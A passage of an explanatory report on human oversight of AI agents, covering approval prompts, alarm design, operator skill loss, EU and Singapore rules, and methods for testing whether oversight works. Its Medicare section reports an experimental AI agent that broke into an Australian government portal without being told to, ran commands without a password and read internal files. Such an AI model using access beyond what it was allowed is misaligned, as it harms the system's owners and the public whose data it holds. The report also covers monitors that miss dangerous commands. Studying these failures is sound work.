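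Even advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right more often than not, so a student who couldn't check it should still have accepted it. Such a label can improve the decision only if it leads the operator to check doubtful advice more effectively. These students spent longer on advice with the lower label but got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues summarise also had mixed results. Pilots deciding how to handle ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when a graph showed the system's current confidence. However, many reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. In studies where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, showing the system's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds didn't help.

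The confidence labels in the student experiment were accurate because the researchers set them. An agent's stated confidence may be inaccurate, and an agent that has misunderstood "old branches" could be confident and wrong. "Not known: whether Dana has copies" is probably more useful than "87% confident", because it gives the operator something to check.

### Levels, grouping and timing

An alarm can have several levels instead of only on and off. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better with a graded alarm ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with an on-off one, presumably because they could better estimate how likely a real problem was.

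In the earlier model of suspicion scores, 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A yes-or-no alarm set on the assumption that misses are costly would flag 74 of the dangerous commands and about 890 harmless ones. If the same software labels scores above 3 "danger" and its other flags "caution", the danger level contains 16 dangerous commands and 13 harmless ones, so more than half of those warnings are correct. But the caution level contains the other 58 dangerous commands among 877 harmless ones, and an operator who learned to ignore it would miss most of the dangerous commands the software had flagged.

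These levels describe how likely a problem is, not how severe it would be. A single scale for both could show orange for a command that will probably break a test and for one with a small chance of destroying the customer database. It would be clearer to state the possible harm in words and use the level only for likelihood, or the other way round. The graded-alarm experiments concerned likelihood, so they don't show whether severity levels help.

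Grouping questions reduces interruptions. In the first Magentic-UI study, six participants wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two of them wanted the questions together in one interruption. Grouping works when one answer suits every item. The twelve merged branches can share a line in the warning, but Dana's two need their own, because an operator approving a mixed group may not notice the exceptions. If all fourteen branches had separate prompts, the operator could start approving them automatically after thirteen similar answers.

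There is less evidence on timing, and the National Academies list how to avoid untimely interruptions among the subjects that need research. They also note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. A small notice about a dangerous command in the corner of the screen has nearly all of these disadvantages, so the warning should appear where the operator is working. If the command can safely be delayed, the warning can wait until the operator finishes typing.

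### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Even with a better display, an operator can still agree without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick agreement and makes a person reason about the decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

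An interface can ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, make them wait for the advice, or let them choose whether to see it. Answering first is meant to prevent anchoring. In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these designs, called forcing functions, significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply explaining the advice. However, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

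The benefits were also larger for people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The operators most inclined to click through a prompt may therefore gain the least.

Extra effort doesn't always frustrate operators. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants who had to take in the situation and the system's assessments put in more effort, but were less frustrated and felt they had performed better. However, those who interacted with the system's measures, rather than just looking at them, tended to find the work more demanding and frustrating.

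The time the step adds each day depends on how often it appears. At 20 seconds per prompt, it would add one minute a day for an operator who sees three prompts and 33 minutes for one who sees 100. With 100 prompts a day, most operators would soon look for a way to turn the step off.

Before revealing the agent's selection, the branch prompt could list the branches on the server with their owners and dates and ask the operator to mark the ones to delete. The software would then compare the two selections. If the agent selected the same 12 branches as the operator plus two more, the prompt would need to ask only about those two. Requiring the operator to type "delete" might take nearly as long, but they could do it without reading any branch names.

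## What must the organisation and the law provide?

Suppose the improved branch warning works, and the operator notices that two of the fourteen branches hold Dana's unfinished work. The employer still has to provide what an interface can't: a few minutes to look at those branches, enough knowledge of the project to tell whether the work matters, a manager who won't hold an unfinished clean-up against the operator, and, if Dana is on leave, the name of someone else who can decide.

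Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by giving particular people the job, training them and settling who is responsible for what. One of their examples is a hospital where software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist reads the scans and makes the decision. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the software's accuracy. The hospital also has to set aside time for the audits and give junior and senior staff a way to reach each other.

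People in different roles can correct different things. The radiologist can fix one patient's report, but only a developer who looks at weeks of results can see that the software keeps missing a certain kind of bleed and retrain it. Coding agents need the same division of labour. An operator can refuse to let the agent delete shared branches, but only the server's administrator can remove the agent's ability to delete them. If the operator has no way to reach the administrator, they may have to refuse the same command every week until somebody approves it by mistake.

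The organisation also has to decide how much it expects of the overseer. Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding aims. Someone who takes over when the AI system fails has to know the current situation. Someone who has to detect errors must recognise them even when the system reports no problem, and training only for takeovers doesn't prepare people to do this. The most ambitious aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave the system's good work unchanged.

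### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to people who oversee agents. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer," even a well-chosen one. Supervising an agent requires awareness of what it is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People maintain these abilities by looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doing the work themselves, and using an agent gives them fewer chances to do so.

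This argument combines problems that take very different amounts of time to fix. With a break, an operator who is tired after fifty prompts may recover by the next morning. One who has lost track of a run can catch up by reading about it. But breaks don't help a programmer who can no longer find a bug without help. That programmer may need weeks of practice, and one who has only ever supervised agents may never have learned how.

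Mitchell and colleagues also describe a loop that could make matters worse. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of success and may train later systems on them. If tired operators approve whatever output sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more output of that kind, and operators will check it even less. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it in any product. A developer could guard against it by comparing approvals with independent audits of the same work before training on the approvals.

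Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better displays and logs would solve the problem, but argue that no display can help an operator who doesn't understand the work or has been approving prompts for six hours. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will soon make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require.

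### How good is the evidence for skill loss?

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out such growths. They compared only procedures done without AI, before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

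A decline like this would matter for oversight, because a doctor has to spot a growth unaided whenever the AI system misses it. It appeared within months, in doctors with long experience. But the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had only become less watchful when the AI was off. A lost ability would call for practice, but a reminder might be enough if the doctors were only less watchful.

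For programmers, the evidence about failing to learn a skill is better than the evidence about losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy comparison. However, the programmers used the assistant for only one short task, and the quiz tested their knowledge of the library, not whether they could catch an agent's mistakes.

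Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because the model is doing part of the task, and people would presumably also show less brain activity when using a calculator. The evidence as a whole makes it reasonable to plan for skill loss, but it doesn't show how quickly an agent's operator loses skill, so an employer can't calculate how much practice is enough.

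### What developers and employers could do

Mitchell and colleagues collect proposals for the developers who build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They ran no tests of their own, and the support for the proposals varies a good deal.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The operator records a view before seeing the agent's | Developer | In experiments with AI advice, similar designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people disliked them |
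| The operator approves consequential actions | Developer | Tested with agents: people caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and did better in Yan's |
| The interface asks "What evidence would change your mind?" at risky moments | Developer | Mitchell and colleagues report no test on approvals of agents' actions |
| Operators take breaks and rotate between tasks | Employer | Vigilance experiments support breaks from monitoring, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
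| Operators regularly work without the agent | Employer | Plausible from the studies of skill loss; Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Operators learn to recognise their own fatigue and bias | Employer | Uncertain: in one survey, developers who knew of incidents reported less careful review |
| Software tracks whether operators ask for more information when stakes rise | Both | A new and untested proposal |

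Developers would slow operators down at the few moments when quick agreement is dangerous. They would also help operators regain awareness. For example, if changes are easy to undo, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the operator can judge them as a whole.

The proposals for employers, such as a compulsory break or a second reviewer who gains nothing from an approval, don't depend on a tired operator's judgement at that moment. This gives them an advantage over reflective questions, which work only if the operator is alert enough to think about them.

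Working without the agent may also reduce output less than people expect. If a developer gets 50% more done with an agent, working without it for half a day each week lowers their total output by only about 3% compared with using it all week. The practice has to include the skills needed for oversight, such as finding faults in unfamiliar code, and a developer who spends the half-day on easy tasks may learn little. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would combine practice with a rest from monitoring.

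When operators rotate during a long task, each new one has to learn what the agent has done and what it plans to do next. A team that changes operators every hour may therefore have a rested operator who doesn't understand the run. It would make more sense to change operators when the agent finishes a piece of work, with some overlap between the two shifts.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny, such as maximising output, and keep the overseer separate from whoever benefits when the agent's work is approved. A programmer who uses a coding agent alone can't separate these roles, but a company could require a colleague to approve the few actions that affect other people. Monitoring how quickly operators approve actions could reveal fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and managers could use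 the data to judge performance. Operators who know the software is timing them could also wait before clicking.

### The Medicare portal: a warning that arrived late

In 2026, it took almost three months for an organisation to hear that an AI agent had broken into its system, and no approval prompt could have shortened the delay.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. In one task, the agent was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company's statement as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way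 to run commands on the server without a password and used this to read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from 18 June in California (early on 19 June in Australia), using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
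|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

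The longest delay came before OpenAI's security team had recorded anything. The team found the breach only by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs, far more than people could have watched. Shortening this delay would take software that detects a break-in during a run and alerts someone with the authority to stop the run.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but waited to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its account was still incomplete after the wait. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. During the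 wait, the portal stayed online with a flaw that an attacker could have used. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI had sent its warning to an Australian government address where the public can report security problems, and it sat there for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's staff sensibly spent several days checking that the flaw was real, and rated the incident "low impact". That rating may have been fair for the data involved, but it didn't account for an AI agent breaking into a government system without anyone telling it to. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after someone in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had contacted it. The staff were doing their jobs, but an ordinary scale for rating data breaches gave them no reason to escalate this incident quickly.

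OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and accepts that the company should have handled its response better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will add monitoring during training. The drawback of immediate notice is that some early reports will be wrong or trivial, and OpenAI has already contacted more than 100 organisations worldwide. A short first warning with details to follow would be easier for a small security team to handle than a long report that may need correcting.

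Even if AI companies notified the government better, it would still depend on them to learn of breaches. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

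On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings, so the public still has no answer to that question. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately. But the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

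### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties on human oversight, though they don't apply yet. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A coding agent that tidies up branches would normally fall outside Article 14.

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to take, or do both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to:

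- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For some uses of biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

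The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its main duties. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

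The Act therefore covers competence and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen applicants and gives a trained recruiter the power to reverse any rejection. If the recruiter has an hour to confirm 500 rejections, each applicant gets about seven seconds. A regulator could argue that the recruiter lacks the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't specify how much time would be enough.

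### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has relied more on guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's capabilities before deploying it, choose when a person must approve its actions, and check whether that oversight works. The Singapore Consensus also ties human decisions to risk and reversibility.

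Banks also have guidance from their regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes it in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. In its guidelines on AI risk, the regulator urges financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detail on how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person.

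Pan thinks a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may warrant human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. He wants banks to be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. That gives banks a strong reason to cut reviews, but the estimate doesn't measure the losses those reviews prevented. MongoDB sells technology to companies that build AI systems, so it has an interest in banks automating more. Still, a bank that can't name the risk behind a checkpoint will struggle to give its reviewer enough time or the right training.

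### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people often blame the human operator closest to it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

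One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the display had misled them about the fact they most needed.

Approval prompts could easily create the same problem. After a coding agent deletes Dana's work, the log shows that the operator clicked "allow", but it may not show that the prompt left out Dana's name, that it was the ninetieth prompt of the day, or that the operator's manager had complained about delays the week before. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A fair investigation would need a record of what the operator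 saw, how much time they had and who set their workload.

Operators can still be at fault. In the Uber crash, the driver wasn't watching the road and the car warned them too late, and both facts matter. It would be reasonable to judge operators by what they could have prevented with the information, time and authority they had, and to apply the same standard to the managers and engineers who set those limits.

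Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian review recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable for certain wrongdoing on its behalf unless the company can show that it took reasonable steps to prevent it. If Australia created one for AI agents, a company that had saved money on monitoring couldn't defend itself just by blaming the employee who approved the action.

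## How can a team test whether its design works under realistic conditions?

Even if a company's branch clean-up agent has a clear warning, trained operators and a person on call, the company has to test the agent, display and operator together to find out whether anyone would save Dana's work on an ordinary afternoon. It also has to decide before the test which results would be good enough.

### What to measure

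The test has to measure both the catch rate and the number of wrongful interventions, in which the operator blocks or changes a harmless action. This requires harmless cases in the test and someone who knows which ones they are.

The team should also time the operators. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for testing an AI system in an ambulance service, measures time to recognition and time to action separately. Slow recognition calls for a better warning, while slow action may call for a better stop button. Average times can hide a slow operator. If nine operators press the stop button after 10 seconds and the tenth presses it after five minutes, the average is 39 seconds, but the tenth operator was too late to stop a deletion that finishes within a minute.

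A design can also reach a high catch rate because people work harder during the test than anyone could all day. The National Academies describe workload and situation awareness as well-studied measures, and researchers also time how long people take to recover control when they have not been following the work. A one-hour test with fresh volunteers will miss much of the strain, so some measurements should come from the end of a normal shift.

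Finally, the team has to check whether the intervention improved the result. An operator who refuses the whole deletion saves Dana's two branches but leaves the other twelve in place. Another operator refuses, but the agent then deletes the same branches with a different command. Both refusals count as catches. The team would learn more by checking the server an hour later to see whether Dana's branches are still there and the other twelve are gone.

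### Why separate scores don't predict the team's

Suppose an automated reviewer catches 70% of dangerous deletions when tested alone, and operators catch 80% when tested alone. If either can stop a deletion and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 94%. If the reviewer misses every deletion that the operators miss, the two together will catch only 80%. If the reviewer only advises, and the operators always follow its advice, the team will catch 70%, which is worse than the operators would do alone.

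The two separate scores are the same in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the person and the software miss the same things, and in how the software's advice changes what the person does. In Anthropic's experiment the misses overlapped, since testers refused only six of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, when they would have refused about 16 if the misses had been unrelated.

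### Joint activity testing

Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes a method for measuring how well people and software perform together as the work gets harder. The tester chooses cases ranging from ones the software handles well to ones where it misleads, and gives them to people with and without the software. A graph of joint performance against difficulty shows whether the team's performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. The aim is to predict how the team will cope with situations that nobody tested.

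Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) applied the method to nursing in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past cases from intensive care. For each case, participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients who had an emergency and low for the others.

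The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI-written notes that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the notes.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases unaided. If they normally rated emergencies 4 points above other patients, a 100% loss would mean a misleading prediction moved their rating 4 points in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look routine.

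The software's wrong predictions led the nurses to make these mistakes even on cases that they handled easily without AI. Before the test, the nurses and the software had seemed to complement each other, since the software struggled with some cases that nurses found simple. A designer who had compared only their separate scores might have expected the nurses to correct the software on those cases.

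Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants followed it even when the highlighted data didn't support it. More explanation also didn't help the people who checked Magentic-UI's answers find more errors.

An average would have hidden all this. Suppose predictions improve performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and reduce it by 110% in the tenth. The average is a 43% improvement, and a hospital that saw only this figure might install the software without knowing that it worsens performance in one case out of ten.

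Most of the experiment's participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff resist bad predictions better. Participants rated patients on a screen and could not examine them or ask a colleague. The largest losses come from the most misleading predictions, so a typical error would probably do less damage. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that joint testing needs expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing software alone.

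For the branch agent, the test should include summaries that are right, partly right and badly wrong. If every summary is right, the team will learn only that a good summary saves time.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

People in an experiment know they are in one, which can change how they behave. A planted-error test partly avoids this problem by putting a known fault into otherwise normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it.

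Airport security is the established example. While a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that the threat was artificial and removes it so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener misses it, the software shows that an artificial threat was missed. The airport can then measure how often screeners catch these threats during ordinary shifts, and screeners see more threats than real luggage would provide.

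A harness can do the same for a coding agent by showing an approval prompt for an action that it will not carry out. If the operator approves, the harness only shows a message explaining the test. The message has to appear immediately, because an operator who believes that the agent has tried to delete Dana's work might phone her or shut down the server.

Planted faults change the operator's expectations. In the earlier model of suspicion scores, an operator who weighs both kinds of error equally catches 10% of dangerous commands when one command in 100 is dangerous. If planted faults raise the share to one in ten, the same operator should lower the threshold and catch 46%. The catch rate measured during the tests would then be over four times the rate before them. The gain in safety is real while the planting continues, but it would disappear if the team stopped after a successful trial.

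Planted commands are hard to make realistic. Screeners could learn to recognise artificial threats by some flaw in the image, and operators could notice that a planted command has nothing to do with the current task, so passing the test wouldn't show that they can spot a real danger. A more realistic method is to plant the cause of the error. With Dana's agreement, the team could create a branch in her name with unmerged work, give it a name that looks old, and let the agent find it. If the agent then proposes deleting the branch, the test will cover both whether the system shows the risk and whether the operator notices it. The harness would still have to hold the deletion.

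The planted faults may also differ from the real ones. Suppose operators catch 90% of obviously destructive commands and 30% of deletions that are dangerous only because of who owns the branch. If 80% of the planted faults are obvious ones, the test gives a catch rate of 78%. If 80% of the real faults are ownership ones, the real rate is 42%. A team can reduce this difference by basing planted faults on its own incidents and near misses, and by reporting a separate catch rate for each type of fault, but it can't plant a type that nobody has thought of.

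Operators should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, operators have a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which will raise both the catch rate and the number of wrongful refusals.

### How many tests are enough?

Even a large test leaves some uncertainty about the catch rate. For a share p measured in n independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

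p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Anthropic's testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a refusal rate of 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any difference between paid testers and developers at work.

The formula fails when nobody misses anything, because it gives an interval of zero width. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 3/n for n tests, as it is for an agent with a clean record, so an operator with a perfect score on 100 tests could still have a miss rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of no misses in 100 independent tests is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

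The trials also have to be independent. Each of Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command, but a small team has to test the same people repeatedly. If five operators take 20 tests each, the results partly reflect who those five are. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of trials per person and ρ is how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the 100 trials are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. Even if the five operators missed nothing, the miss rate for operators in general could then be as high as about 13%.

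Comparing two designs also takes many trials. A team would need about 97 independent trials of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. Small teams can find serious weaknesses this way, but they will rarely be able to tell which of two fairly good warnings is better.

### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

A catch rate measures how often someone intervened, and it can be high even if the interventions achieve little. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures the effect of an intervention by restoring the situation and running it with and without the intervention.

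They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, correct stock levels and write to customers. The simulation always responds to the same action in the same way, so the researchers can return to the exact state before any step. The test works as follows:

1. A supervisor watches a recorded run without knowing how it ends.
2. Before each irreversible action, including the agent's declaration that the task is complete, the supervisor either lets the action go ahead or replaces it with one other action. It can intervene only once per run.
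3. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone, five times.
4. They restore the same state again, carry out the agent's original action, and let the agent continue five more times.

The intervention's effect is the success rate in step 3 minus the success rate in step 4. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five without it, the effect is 60 percentage points. Step 4 is needed because agents vary from run to run and sometimes recover without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without step 4, a team could have credited a supervisor with those successes.

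All the supervisors were AI models standing in for people. They watched 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on success in failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
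| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

These supervisors were close to perfect when judged by how often they stepped in, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than half. Two supervisors that intervened in every failing run differed by 13 points in how much they helped.

Canale and Soulis also gave four of these models the complete record of each failed run, told them it had failed, and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than when it supervised live, with an effect of 45.2 points compared with 30.6. For the other three models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. As a live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake afterward.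 If people differ in the same way, a company shouldn't choose its operators by how well they explain past incidents.

An intervention can also do harm. In one failed run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine of the 13 models that reviewed the finished run rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with its original action.

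The results come from one simulation with small models as agents. The researchers kept only runs that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded, and 71% of those were failures, far more than an operator would normally see. Wrongful interventions did little damage because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The experiment also can't measure approval fatigue in a person making about 17 decisions per run, because a model doesn't get bored.

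The method would work with people. A team can copy a code repository as often as it likes, stop the agent before the deletion, record an operator's decision, and let the agent finish on separate copies with and without that decision.

### A field trial in breast screening

Even a good simulation leaves things out. The National Academies describe software for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the developers discovered only there. Agents are still rarely tested in real work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports of systems that met its criteria, and only two of those reports evaluated nurses and AI working together on live cases.

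A much larger trial tested AI in breast screening, although the AI was not an agent. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

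The score rates the patient's risk of cancer, not how likely the software is to be wrong. If the software overlooks a cancer and gives a low score, it also removes the second radiologist who might have seen it. An automated reviewer that decides which of an agent's actions reach a person has the same weakness.

The main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening and before the next is due, including those the screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

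| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc's headline presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, which the trial did not establish. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it was at most 20% worse, and the interval's upper limit of 18% is within that margin. They can reasonably claim that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, while radiologists did far less reading.

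*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. At that rate, 100 women would need about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of about 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading, which is close to what would be expected from the design.

Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers and missed 82 that appeared later, while screening without it found 262 and missed 93. AI support therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The groups were random and almost equal in size, so they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Some of the extra 76 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, and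 some may never have made the woman ill. Only longer follow-up can separate these. A team testing an agent has the same difficulty when operators stop more actions, because some of those actions would never have hurt anyone.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement in ordinary work and followed the patients afterwards, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of accuracy scores. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the help with reading. The average also doesn't show how radiologists responded when the software was badly wrong, which the nursing experiment tested. The result applies only to this arrangement. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against combining the trials into one figure because they were designed to answer different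 questions.

### A test plan for the branch clean-up

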